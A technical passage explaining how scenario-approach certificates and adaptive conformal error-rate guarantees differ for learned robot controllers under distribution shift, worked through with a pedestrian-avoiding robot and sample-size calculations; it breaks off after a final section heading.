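# Per-certificate probability guarantees and long-run error-rate guarantees for learned controllers under distribution shift

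## What the two kinds of guarantee say

A learned controller chooses a machine's actions using a rule whose parameters come from data instead of a hand-built model. The term also covers any learned part the rule relies on, such as a network that predicts where people will walk or a filter that overrides dangerous commands. Self-driving cars and mobile robots use such controllers because nobody can write down an exact model of a road or a crowd. For the same reason, nobody can usually prove that the controller will never break its safety constraint, a condition it must meet while running, such as keeping a minimum distance from people. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, attribute the fragility of learned components partly to differences between their training data and the conditions they operate in. Statistical methods can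 still bound how often failures occur.

Two families of methods supply such bounds, and a figure such as 5% means something different in each. The scenario approach, from control engineering, treats the recorded data as a sample from one fixed distribution and certifies one finished design. A 5% bound here means that, with high confidence, the design fails on at most 5% of new cases from that distribution. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, assumes nothing about where the data come from. It keeps correcting the machine's predictions during operation, and its 5% bound applies to the fraction of errors over a long run.

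### A robot among pedestrians

Suppose a mobile robot is crossing a station hall. At every step, a learned predictor predicts where a pedestrian will be one step later, and the robot stays out of a circle of radius r metres around that point. Its sensors then measure the pedestrian's true position. An error occurs when the pedestrian ends up outside the circle, that is, when S > r, where S is the distance between the predicted and true positions.

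An error is not necessarily a collision, since the robot may be far away. But if the robot keeps its required clearance from the edge of every circle, and every pedestrian stays inside their own, nobody comes too close. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to a four-legged robot. It proves that the long-run fraction of steps with too little clearance is at most the target error rate, plus a term that vanishes with time, plus the fraction of steps on which the robot lost track of a pedestrian or found no manoeuvre that passed its own safety check. Calibrating the margin does not bound this last fraction, so the designers can only count those steps.

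The rest depends on what one assumes about the sequence of encounters. The strongest assumption is that they are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from the same distribution. Exchangeability is weaker and requires only that they have the same joint distribution in every order. A shuffled pack of cards is exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but the cards are not independent, because the first 51 determine the last. Stationarity means that the distribution of new encounters stays the same over time. Arbitrary shift places no restriction on the sequence, which may even come from an adversary who watches the robot and reacts to it.

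Crowd navigation researchers expect distribution shift. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, test their robot on crossing flows, merging flows and altered walking speeds, and *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) adds a switch from individual walkers to groups. The robot can also cause the shift, because people walk differently around a machine that gives them more room. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) models this by letting the distribution depend on the deployed decision. Its basic guarantee uses data collected under an old decision to give a bound for a new one, but the bound applies to the distribution that the old decision produced. For the station robot, that distribution describes how the crowd moved around the robot's previous version.

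### The certificate for a finished design

Suppose the engineers record N encounters, choose r from them and then freeze it. Each recorded encounter is a scenario, one sampled instance of the uncertainty. The violation probability of the design, V(r) = P(S > r), is the probability that a new encounter from the same distribution ends in an error. The engineers cannot compute V, because they do not know the distribution. The certificate bounds it all the same:

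P^N{ V(design) > ε } ≤ β

The guarantee contains one probability inside another. V is the probability of failure on one new encounter, and P^N is the probability over the draw of the N recorded encounters. With ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, at most one data collection in a million would lead the engineers to a margin that fails on more than 5% of new encounters. Once the data are collected, V(r) is fixed but unknown and either exceeds ε or does not, so β bounds the failure rate of the procedure that chose the margin r.

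*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) uses this same form to compare three ways of validating a predicted set of states, all of which assume i.i.d. data. With one of them, the scenario approach, engineers can certify a design using the same data that they used to produce it, so they don't need to set aside a separate test set. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) stresses this practical advantage. Engineers also don't need to know the data's distribution, only to assume that one exists.

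The definition of a confidence bound in *Improved Compression Bounds for Scenario Decision Making* (2025) requires the bound to hold for every probability distribution, as long as the recorded encounters and the new one are drawn from the same distribution. The bound therefore does not protect against a change in distribution between them.

### The long-run rate for every sequence

Now let the margin move. The robot starts with some r, and after each step ACI widens it if there was an error and narrows it if there was none. Let err_t equal 1 if the pedestrian at step t ended up outside the circle, and 0 otherwise. With a target error rate α, the guarantee is

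| (1/T) Σ err_t − α | ≤ C/T, for every sequence and every T,

where the sum runs over the first T steps. The formula contains no probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove it for data that "might even be deterministic rather than random", with C = (B + η)/η, where B is the largest possible prediction error and η is a constant step size.

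If the predictor is never wrong by more than 2 metres and η is 0.1 metres, then C is 21, so the number of errors always stays within 21 of αT. At α = 0.05, that allows between 0 and 26 errors in the first 100 steps, between 29 and 71 in the first 1,000, and between 479 and 521 in the first 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weak early in deployment. Other online methods can converge even more slowly. For example, the bound of Guo and colleagues limits errors only from above, and its excess term shrinks roughly as 1/log T.

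| | Certificate | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|
| What is random | The N recorded encounters and the new one | Nothing needs to be |
| What is fixed | The distribution, and the design once tuned | The update rule and α |
| When it applies | Before deployment, to the finished design | To the total after T steps |
| What the robot must observe later | Nothing | The outcome of each prediction |
| What it gives for the next decision | An error probability of at most ε, unless the sample was one of the bad draws that β allows for | No bound |

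The need for later observation is a burden when the robot predicts several steps ahead, as the robots of Li and colleagues do, because it learns the size of each prediction error only when the pedestrian's true position comes into view. By then the margin may have changed several times, so Guo and colleagues store each forecast with the threshold that applied to it and check the outcome against that record when it arrives. If a pedestrian disappears behind a pillar, the robot gets no outcome to compare. The certificate avoids this bookkeeping, but a controller that collects no outcomes cannot detect a change in the crowd.

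Suppose the robot in the example has made exactly 50 errors in 1,000 steps. Twenty more errors in a row would still leave the total within the bound. The long-run guarantee therefore does not imply "a 5% chance of error at each step", and on an arbitrary sequence that phrase may not even have a meaning. The pedestrian's positions are then just a list. The earlier entries determine the prediction and the margin at step t, the next entry determines whether err_t is 0 or 1, and there is no distribution from which to compute a chance. If we assume that a random process generated the list, the probability of an error at step t exists, but the guarantee does not limit it, and it could be 0 at most steps and 1 at the rest. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a guarantee on the probability at each time point requires some assumption about the data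 stream.

### Marginal, conditional and realised error rates

Ordinary split conformal prediction, the method from which ACI grew, offers a third sort of statement that people often mistake for one of the other two. The engineers fit the predictor on one part of their data. On the other part, a calibration set of n encounters, they compute the prediction errors S₁, …, Sₙ and sort them. They then set r to the value in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 calibration encounters and α = 0.05, r is the 95th smallest error. If the calibration encounters and the new one are exchangeable, then

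P( S_new > r ) ≤ α,

because the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

This is a marginal probability, averaged over the draw of the calibration data as well as over the new encounter. If many teams each recorded 99 encounters in the same hall and built a robot this way, the error probability averaged over all the teams would be 5%. But a passenger meets one team's robot, and that robot's error probability depends on the data its team collected. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, if encounters are i.i.d. and there are no ties, the probability of a correct prediction set given the calibration data follows an exact Beta distribution, here with parameters 95 and 5. So even though the marginal guarantee holds, about 44% of the teams would have a robot with an error probability above 5%, and about one team in forty would have a robot above 10%.

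The certificate bounds the share of such unlucky teams. If every team used the largest of its 99 recorded errors as the margin, instead of the 95th, only about 0.6% of them would have a robot above 5%. That is a certificate with ε = 0.05 and β of roughly 0.006, but it makes the circle wider. Bringing β down to 10⁻⁶ with the same rule requires 270 encounters under the scenario bound. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) makes the relation between the two guarantees precise. The violation probability is a random variable because it depends on the sample. A marginal guarantee bounds its mean, whereas a certificate bounds its upper tail. Bounding the conditional rate tightly from both above and below takes far more data. Dietrich and colleagues calculate that keeping it within half a percentage point of 5%, with β = 10⁻⁹, takes 72,347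 calibration samples.

Moving from a marginal to a conditional guarantee also requires a stronger assumption than exchangeability. In the card example, suppose someone writes 100 known encounters on 100 cards, shuffles them, calibrates the robot on the first 99 and tests it on the last. The order is exchangeable, and the marginal error probability is exactly 5% if no two prediction errors are equal. But the first 99 cards reveal the last one, so the error probability given the calibration data equals 1 for 5% of shuffles and 0 for the other 95%. A slightly larger n does not fix this, which is why the certificate needs i.i.d. data while split conformal prediction needs only exchangeability.

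Lindemann and colleagues explain that checking the two probabilities also requires different experiments. For a marginal rate, one draws a fresh calibration set and a single test case, notes whether the prediction was right, and repeats this many times. In their robot example, 500 repetitions with a 95% target gave coverage between 94.7% and 96.3%, depending on the size of the calibration set. Checking a conditional rate means running many test cases against a single calibration set.

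An operator's log instead records a realised frequency, which is the number of errors one robot made over a given period divided by the number of steps it took. ACI controls this quantity. If the encounters are i.i.d. and the margin stays fixed, the realised frequency settles near that robot's own V(r), which need not be α. Without such assumptions, it describes only the steps already taken. A robot that makes no errors in 900 quiet steps and 50 errors in 100 rush-hour steps has the same realised error rate, 5%, as one that errs on every twentieth step all day.

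## Proofs that assume a fixed distribution: the scenario bound

The certificate for the station robot's margin comes from optimisation theory. In many design problems, safety depends on an uncertain quantity δ, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's movement. A design x is safe for a given δ if f(x, δ) ≤ 0. Robust optimisation looks for a design that is safe for every possible δ. This usually means infinitely many constraints, and efficient solution methods exist only for special cases. Chance-constrained optimisation allows failure with probability up to ε, but these problems are also extremely hard to solve exactly.

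Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proposed to draw N values of δ at random and impose only those N constraints:

minimise cᵀx subject to f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

This is the scenario program, and if it is convex, ordinary software can solve it. The program leaves out the constraints that were not drawn, so the guarantee depends on how many of those the solution violates. Calafiore and Campi proved that the solution's violation probability V, averaged over the draw of the data, is at most d/(N + 1), where d is the number of decision variables. A small average means that V can rarely be large, and from this they derived a certificate that holds once N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1. For a single variable, with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, this requires 20 million scenarios. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) brought the method to control engineering,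 and two years later an exact formula reduced the number of scenarios required in this example to 270.

### The proof for a single margin

The station robot's engineers choose one number, the radius r, which they want small because wide circles block the robot's path. Their scenario program minimises r subject to Sᵢ ≤ r for each of the N recorded prediction errors Sᵢ. The solution is the largest recorded error.

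Assume that the errors have a continuous distribution, and let r_ε be the smallest radius that a new error exceeds with probability exactly ε. Nobody knows r_ε, but the proof only needs it to exist. The chosen margin is bad, meaning V(r) > ε, exactly when r < r_ε. Since r is the largest recorded error, this happens exactly when all N recorded errors lie below r_ε. Each of them does so with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others, so

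P^N{ V(r) > ε } = (1 − ε)^N.

If individual error values can have positive probability, the equality becomes "at most". The probabilities can be multiplied because the errors are independent. The distribution must be fixed so that every recorded error has the same chance of falling below r_ε and the next encounter comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The robot's predictor must have been trained on other data, because a network usually makes smaller errors on encounters it trained on, and those errors would not come from the same distribution as errors on new encounters.

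Setting (1 − ε)^N ≤ β gives the number of encounters the engineers need:

| ε | β = 10⁻⁶ | β = 10⁻¹⁰ | β = 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 270 | 449 | 898 |
| 0.01 | 1,375 | 2,292 | 4,583 |
| 0.001 | 13,809 | 23,015 | 46,029 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 million | 23.0 million | 46.1 million |

The number of encounters required grows much faster as ε shrinks than as β shrinks. At ε = 0.05, making β ten times smaller adds about 45 encounters, whereas making ε ten times smaller multiplies the total by roughly ten. A robot that recorded one independent encounter a minute, day and night, would need 26 years to reach ε = β = 10⁻⁶. Safety engineers face the same obstacle when they try to show by testing that failures are rare.

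With 270 encounters, the mean of V is 1/271, or 0.37%, so most teams that follow the recipe get a margin whose V is far below 5%. The 5% figure covers teams that happen to draw an unlucky sample of encounters.

### Support constraints and convexity

If the predictor tends to place pedestrians too far to the left, the engineers can choose the centre of the circle as well as its radius, which makes three decision variables. They record each prediction error as a point in the plane and look for the smallest circle that encloses all N points. Campi and Garatti use this problem as an example in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008). Two or three points on the edge determine the circle, and removing any of the others does not change it.

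Campi and Garatti call a constraint a support constraint if removing it changes the solution. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and a program is convex if each constraint allows a convex set of designs. A convex program has at most d support constraints, however many scenarios the engineers collect.

The limit of d follows from Helly's theorem. If finitely many convex sets in d-dimensional space have no common point, then some d + 1 of them have none. Here the sets are the N sets of designs that the constraints allow, plus the set of all designs with a lower objective value than the optimum. No design lies in all of these sets, so some d + 1 of them have no common point. The set of lower-value designs must be among them, because the constraint sets all contain the optimum. The d constraints behind the other sets therefore rule out every lower-value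 design. If the optimum is unique, the engineers can delete any other constraint without changing the design.

Now suppose that the number of support constraints is always exactly d, apart from events of probability zero. Campi and Garatti call such problems fully supported. Take m scenarios, and let v be the violation probability of the design that the first d produce on their own. The other m − d scenarios all satisfy that design with probability (1 − v)^(m−d), and in that case the first d are the support constraints. Every group of d scenarios has the same chance of being the supporting group, and exactly one group is, so

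C(m, d) · E[(1 − v)^(m−d)] = 1 for every m ≥ d,

where C(m, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from m. Only one distribution of v satisfies all these equations at once, P(v ≤ t) = t^d. Setting m = N and keeping only the cases with v > ε gives

P^N{ V > ε } = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1.

For every other convex problem, the sum is an upper bound. The disc problem is one of these, because two opposite points sometimes determine the disc without a third.

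The sum equals the probability of at most d − 1 errors in N independent trials, each with error probability ε. With d = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the engineers need 374 encounters with d = 3 instead of 270 with d = 1, so the freedom to move the centre requires 104 more encounters. For ten variables and β = 10⁻⁵, Campi and Garatti list 581 scenarios at ε = 0.05 and 2,942 at ε = 0.01, where the earlier bound required 1,344 and 8,675. *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) gives a simpler rule, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d). This rule is conservative, and the engineers with a single margin would need 593 encounters instead of 270.

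Without convexity, a design can depend on all of its data. If the engineers replaced the disc with N tiny discs, one around each recorded error, the new shape would contain them all, but almost every new error would fall outside it. Neural networks are not convex in their weights, and even if they were, the convex bound would require very many scenarios for a network with a million weights. Practitioners therefore usually train the network on separate data, freeze it, and apply the scenario program to a few remaining numbers, such as a margin.

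Later theory does not need convexity because it uses the number of scenarios that the finished design depends on. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the approach to decisions that need not come from optimisation, and Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) give the current form in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*. The design rule must ignore the order of the data, keep the design when all new scenarios satisfy it, and change the design when one does not. The complexity of the design is the size of the smallest irreducible subset of the data that reproduces it, and the engineers compute ε from this number after they have seen the result.

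For the largest-error margin, the complexity is 1. With N = 270 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives ε = 7.1% instead of 5% because the complexity is not fixed in advance. For the N tiny discs, the complexity is N and the formula gives ε = 100%, which is correct but uninformative.

The new result of Carè and colleagues lets engineers certify, without new data, a stricter property that they did not use in the design. Suppose they want to know how often a pedestrian will end up outside a circle 10 centimetres smaller than the one they chose. If three of the 270 recorded errors fall outside the smaller circle, including the one that set r, the complexity rises to 3 and the bound to 8.8%.

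### The link to conformal prediction

Split conformal calibration, which sets r to a high-ranking error instead of the largest one, fits the same theory. O'Sullivan and colleagues treat it as a scenario program with one variable and some discarded constraints: minimise r subject to Sᵢ ≤ r for all but k of the N recorded errors. The probability that the margin is bad becomes

P^N{ V > ε } = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, k.

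This is the formula for k + 1 decision variables, so discarding one error requires as much extra data as adding one variable. The mean of V, (k + 1)/(N + 1), reproduces the marginal conformal guarantee. For the earlier margin from 99 encounters, k is 4 and the mean is 5%. The formula is the calibration-conditional guarantee. The engineers need 459 encounters to discard the four largest errors and still certify ε = 0.05 with β = 10⁻⁶, and they must choose the number four before they look at the data.

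O'Sullivan and colleagues also proved the link in the other direction, deriving the bound on the mean of V in a scenario program from conformal prediction. Calafiore's 2026 sequel extends that derivation to designs that discard data. Suppose we add the new encounter to the N old ones and design again. If the old design fails on the new encounter, that encounter must either be discarded or help to determine the new design. Otherwise the new design would be the same as the old one, and it would have to satisfy an encounter that the old one violates. At most k + d of the N + 1 encounters are discarded or help to determine the design, and under exchangeability the new one is as likely as any other to be among them. The mean of V is therefore at most (k + d)/(N + 1). With k = 0 this is the 2005 theorem of Calafiore and Campi.

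The sequel's general result covers only the mean. To get a certificate for problems with several variables and discarded data, O'Sullivan and colleagues rely on a theorem with stricter conditions. The problem must be fully supported, and the engineers must discard d scenarios at a time, removing the current support constraints and solving again.

### What "for each design" means

The probability β applies to repeated collections of data. Any particular certificate is either true or false, so it is not literally a probability guarantee for each design. Saying that *these* 270 encounters leave a one-in-a-million chance of a bad margin would require a prior probability for each possible distribution of errors, and the theory is designed not to need one.

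Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, found a mistake of this kind in three works from 2024 that certify autonomous systems, two of them with neural-network controllers. Those works score a test run 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, then apply conformal calibration to the scores to get a set of possible scores for the next run. The set {0} predicts a safe run, and {0, 1} means the run could be safe or unsafe.

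Coppola and Mazo work through a case with only two test runs and a rule that returns {0, 1} if both were unsafe and {0} otherwise. Suppose the true failure rate is 30% and the tolerated rate is 20%. The theorem then guarantees that at least 4% of calibration draws yield a set that covers the next score with probability 80% or more. This is true, since both runs fail in 9% of draws and {0, 1} always covers the next score. In the other 91% of draws, the output is {0}, which covers it with probability only 70%. An engineer who reports a failure rate below 20% whenever the output is {0} is therefore wrong every time, even though the theorem holds.

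For a finished controller, they instead recommend running it N times on fresh scenarios, counting the failures, and computing an ordinary binomial confidence interval. With no failures in 270 runs, the one-sided interval gives V ≤ 5% at β = 10⁻⁶, by the same arithmetic as the margin proof. One failure raises the bound to 6.0%. The scenario approach avoids these extra runs.

The standard reply to worries about β is that engineers can make it so small that the distinction stops mattering. Campi, Garatti and Prandini describe a "bad set" of possible data collections, such as one that contains the same scenario N times. The sample size depends on β only through its logarithm, so they consider 10⁻¹⁰ or even 10⁻²⁰ practical. This is a good reply to worries about unlucky sampling. It also supports a modified version of the "for each design" claim. A company with 1,000 designs that wants all its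 certificates to be true together, except with probability 10⁻⁶, can give each one β = 10⁻⁹. At ε = 0.05, that takes 405 encounters per design instead of 270.

The company still has to divide its total allowed probability of error among all its certificates. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) objects in a footnote that an earlier method reuses the same β at several stages of inference, so the chance of an error somewhere could exceed β. The same problem arises for a team that recalibrates every night, or that tries twenty margins on twenty data sets and keeps the smallest.

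A β of 10⁻²⁰ also does not account for the chance that the assumptions are false. Nobody can be that sure that tomorrow's crowd will follow the recorded distribution, and once β is far below any reasonable doubt about this, reducing it further makes the guarantee little more trustworthy.

A guarantee for the design is also not a guarantee for each encounter. If one pedestrian in fifty is running and the margin fails for every runner, V is 2%, so a 5% certificate is true. V also doesn't measure how bad a violation is. Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example in which x must be at least one million if δ falls in a region of probability 10⁻⁶, and at least zero otherwise. Robust optimisation returns x = 1,000,000. Any tolerance above one in a million allows x = 0, which falls short by a million whenever δ falls in that region.

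### From one decision to a mission

If a robot makes 1,000 decisions on a trip and each fails independently with probability 0.001, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Without independence, it can be anything from 0.1% to 100%. It is 100% if exactly one decision fails on every trip and that decision is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, since each decision then still fails with probability 0.001.

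One remedy is to divide the tolerance among the steps and certify each one at ε = 0.00005. This keeps the failure probability of a 1,000-step trip below 5%, however the steps depend on one another. With β = 10⁻⁶ it takes about 276,000 independent encounters. The other remedy is to treat a whole trip as one scenario. The engineers record 270 independent trips, take the largest prediction error from each, and set r to the largest of those 270 numbers. The one-dimensional proof applies without change, and V is now the probability that a new trip contains a prediction error larger than r. The total amount of data is similar, since 270 trips contain 270,000 steps, but the steps within a trip may now depend on one another in any way, as a real pedestrian's movements do.

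Campi, Garatti and Prandini used this device in a control problem with a random disturbance. Each scenario was a disturbance over 300 time steps, and the constraint required the control signal to stay within the actuator's limits at every step. The problem had three decision variables regardless of the run's length, so a longer run did not require more scenarios.

When a robot plans ten steps ahead, a single radius for all ten is larger than the early steps need, because predictions get worse further ahead. Calafiore's sequel gives a simple rule for separate radii, which certifies each step with its own ε and β and then adds up the ten values of each. For a total of ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁵ divided equally, this rule needs 2,757 recorded ten-step trajectories. A scenario program that chooses all ten radii together has ten variables and needs 581, according to Campi and Garatti's table. With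 the same data, both methods set each radius to the largest recorded error at that step, so the two counts differ only because the proofs differ. The additive rule is still useful when the parts of a system come from different teams or use different calibration methods.

The guarantee also depends on how the engineers build the trajectories. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) applies the scenario bound to a controller that predicts directly from measured data without a model. The method stores the controller's past one-step prediction errors and builds each scenario by drawing a stored error at random for every future step. In simulations of a Boeing 747 and a two-tank system, this controller violated its constraints much less often than the standard version. But because the method draws each error separately, the errors in a scenario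 are independent from step to step. The scenario bound applies to new sequences drawn the same way, and it carries over to real ones only to the extent that real errors are also independent and resemble the stored ones.

### Certificates for systems without a model

A certificate based on recordings of whole trips covers only trips of the same length and starting conditions. Control engineers would like to cover every starting state and an unlimited time, and their usual tool is a barrier function. This is a function h of the system's state that is negative everywhere outside the safe region and, if it is nonnegative at one step, stays nonnegative at the next. If such a function exists, a system that starts where h ≥ 0 never leaves the safe region. With a black-box system, for which only observed transitions are available, engineers can check the one-step condition only at sampled states,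 and they use the scenario bound to derive a certificate from the sample.

The resulting guarantees are weaker than the original condition. The one-step method of Wu, Wagner and colleagues certifies, with confidence 1 − β, that for a large fraction of the states in the safe region, the next state is also safe with high probability. They call guarantees over more steps generally infeasible for black-box systems, unless the engineers know constants that limit how fast the system's behaviour can change between sampled states. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) treats systems with a control input. It shows that some input keeps the system in the certified set from at least a fraction 1 − ε/p of the set's states, where p is the share of the safe region that the set occupies. With ε = 0.01, this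 bound is 98% for a set that fills half the safe region and 80% for one that fills a twentieth.

Both works suggest applying the one-step guarantee again at each step during operation. But "fraction of states" here means fraction of volume, not how often the system visits those states. The certificate would therefore still be true if a controller steered towards the uncertified 2% and stayed there. Wu, Wagner and colleagues accept that their method does not guarantee the safety of every trajectory.

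A certificate can cover unlimited time if the engineers know more about the system. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, assume that the equations of motion are known and that the disturbances are i.i.d. within known limits, so only the disturbances' distribution is unknown. Their method first computes, without samples, a robust invariant set, which is a region that the system cannot leave under any disturbance within the limits. A scenario program then finds a function that, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of disturbances, grows by a fixed factor at every step until the system enters the invariant set. Because the function has a maximum, it can grow this way for at most K steps, so the probability of staying safe forever is at least (1 − ε)^K.

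The guarantee has no time limit because K counts only the steps before the system reaches the invariant set. In the paper's first example, that set fills 10% of the safe region. With ε = 0.03 and β = 0.001, the method certifies 86.9% of the region, with bounds that fall with distance from the set, from 0.97 for K = 1 to 0.86 for K = 5 and 0.63 for K = 15. From one starting state, it certifies a probability of 0.94 for all time, whereas an earlier finite-horizon method's bound falls towards zero beyond 100 steps. In a six-dimensional example, however, only 19% of the region gets a bound of 0.8 or more.

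Wu, Ong and Xue also prove that if the safe region contains no robust invariant set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state. A robot in a crowd is probably in this position. If at every step there is a small fixed chance that a pedestrian lunges into its path faster than it can brake, one eventually will, and no amount of data can produce an infinite-time certificate.

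### From a certificate to a long-run rate

Under the scenario assumptions, a certificate also bounds the long-run error rate. With a frozen margin, the realised error frequency converges to V(r) by the law of large numbers, so the long-run rate is at most ε except in the fraction β of data collections for which V(r) exceeds ε. Convergence is fairly quick. If V(r) is 5%, the standard deviation of the realised frequency after 10,000 encounters is 0.22 percentage points.

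Stationarity alone would not be enough. Suppose the hall has a 95% chance of being calm forever and a 5% chance of being hectic forever, and the margin never fails in a calm hall and always fails in a hectic one. Before anyone knows which kind of hall it is, every encounter has the same 5% chance of an error, but the long-run error rate will be either 0% or 100%.

A long-run error-rate guarantee does not imply a per-certificate guarantee, even when encounters are independent and come from a fixed distribution. Suppose a robot uses an enormous margin for nineteen steps and a margin of zero on the twentieth, then repeats the cycle. Its long-run error rate is 5%, or less if some predictions are perfect, yet it is almost certain to make an error on every twentieth step. If the margin is fixed, we can estimate V(r) from a long error record and use a binomial interval to obtain a certificate. ACI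 keeps changing the margin, so its record combines errors made with many different margins, and their average does not bound the violation probability of the current margin.

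## Proofs of what a change of distribution does to a certificate

The station robot's certificate applies to the distribution of encounters that the engineers recorded, P. Crowds change, so the distribution that the robot meets in use, Q, may differ from P. For a frozen margin r, the certificate bounds the violation probability under P, V_P = P(S > r), but the people in the hall face the violation probability under Q, V_Q = Q(S > r).

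### How much a shift can add

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over all events A of | P(A) − Q(A) |.

It is 0 if the distributions agree and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. An error, S > r, is one such event, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than this maximum:

| V_Q − V_P | ≤ TV(P, Q).

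The inequality holds for every r, including a margin that the engineers chose after looking at their data. With confidence 1 − β, the violation probability in the new crowd is therefore at most ε + TV(P, Q). Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, prove the same for a rule that stops an optimisation program early. A shift of at most ρ in total variation adds at most ρ to the failure probability, both on average over calibration sets and for one fixed calibration set. A lemma in *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) extends the bound to the average of any loss between 0 and 1, so it also covers graded measures of harm, such as how far a pedestrian came inside the required clearance.

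Suppose the robot's prediction errors are uniform between 0 and 1 metre, and the margin is 0.99 metres. Then V_P is 1%. If the crowd becomes less predictable and the errors become uniform between 0 and 1.5 metres, the margin fails whenever the error falls in the top 0.51 metres of that range, so V_Q = 0.51/1.5 = 34%. The two distributions differ most on the event that the error exceeds 1 metre, which has probability 0 under P and 1/3 under Q. TV is therefore 1/3, and the bound on V_Q is 1% + 33.3% = 34.3%, just above the actual 34%.

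More data from the old crowd would not have helped. With ten times as many recordings, the largest error would lie even closer to 1 metre, and V_Q would still be about one third.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because total variation (TV) measures the size of a change but not its direction. If the errors shrink to between 0 and 0.5 metres, TV is 1/2 but V_Q is zero.

How much a shift matters depends on its size relative to ε. If one encounter in fifty now involves a kind of pedestrian the engineers never recorded, and the rest are as before, TV is at most 2%. A 5% certificate then becomes a 7% one, which may be tolerable, but a 0.1% certificate becomes a 2.1% one, which is 21 times as high. Shifts can weaken certificates for whole trips even more. If each step independently has a 0.001 chance of something new, the old and new distributions of 1,000-step trips can differ by as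 much as 0.63 in TV, by the same calculation as for failures on a mission.

A change of distribution can lower coverage only if it changes the prediction errors. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of total variation distances between prediction errors, not between raw data. New lighting in the station changes every camera image, but it doesn't lower coverage if the prediction errors have the same distribution as before.

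The engineers usually cannot calculate the bound because they know neither P nor Q. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation without the two probability densities. The inequality is more useful for explaining how certificates fail. In *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), for example, a robot's 5% bound held under mild changes but failed by a growing amount as a disturbance moved beyond its calibrated range.

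### Arbitrary shift and the next step

If Q can be any distribution, TV can be 1, and the bound permits an error at every step. Srinivas (2025) explains in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* why no method can do better. When the data are arbitrary, a predictor that must be right about the next outcome with high probability essentially has to output the whole outcome space.

Suppose a rule computes a prediction set from past data and the set leaves out some possible outcome y. Any possible outcome can follow any past data, so one of the allowed sequences begins with this data and continues with y, and on that sequence the error is certain. A rule that keeps the error probability below 1 on every sequence must therefore always include every possible outcome.

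Srinivas describes a small exception in a footnote. If the rule draws its prediction set at random, each outcome only has to be in the set with probability 1 − α. Averaged over all outcomes, this means the set must still cover at least 1 − α of the space in expectation. A rule can achieve this while ignoring the data. With α = 0.05, for example, it can divide the space into 20 equal parts and leave out one at random. Each outcome is then in the set with probability 95%, so the guarantee is valid. But it is useless for steering a robot, because the omitted part has nothing to do with where the pedestrian is likely to go. The guarantee also fails if the pedestrian can see which part the robot left out before deciding where to step.

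The station robot cannot save even this 5%, because its prediction sets are circles around a single point, and only a full-size circle contains the most distant possible position. If the predictor can be wrong by up to 2 metres, the robot must use a radius of the full 2 metres on at least 95% of its steps.

A full-size set is sometimes acceptable. A person moving at up to 3 metres per second can travel at most 30 centimetres in a tenth of a second, and a robot can keep clear of that area. This is ordinary worst-case design and requires no data. Over three seconds, the same person can travel 9 metres, and a robot that avoids the whole circle will hardly move in a busy hall. Online methods such as ACI therefore target only the right fraction of errors over many steps, although Srinivas proves that combining this with small sets involves a trade-off.

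A known limit on the shift makes a certificate possible again. *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (Yan, Parise and Bitar, 2022) measures the shift by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the engineers know that the distribution behind every recorded encounter, including the oldest, is within 1 millimetre of the distribution that the robot will meet in use. Then at most 2% of outcomes have to move by more than 5 centimetres, so the engineers treat each recorded error as if it could have been 5 centimetres larger. With 100 candidate margins, permission to discard 1% of the recordings, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the theorem requires 23,026 independent encounters, compared with 5,757 if there is no shift. The theorem assumes the 1-millimetre limit, so the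 engineers need separate evidence for it.

### Shift that the controller causes

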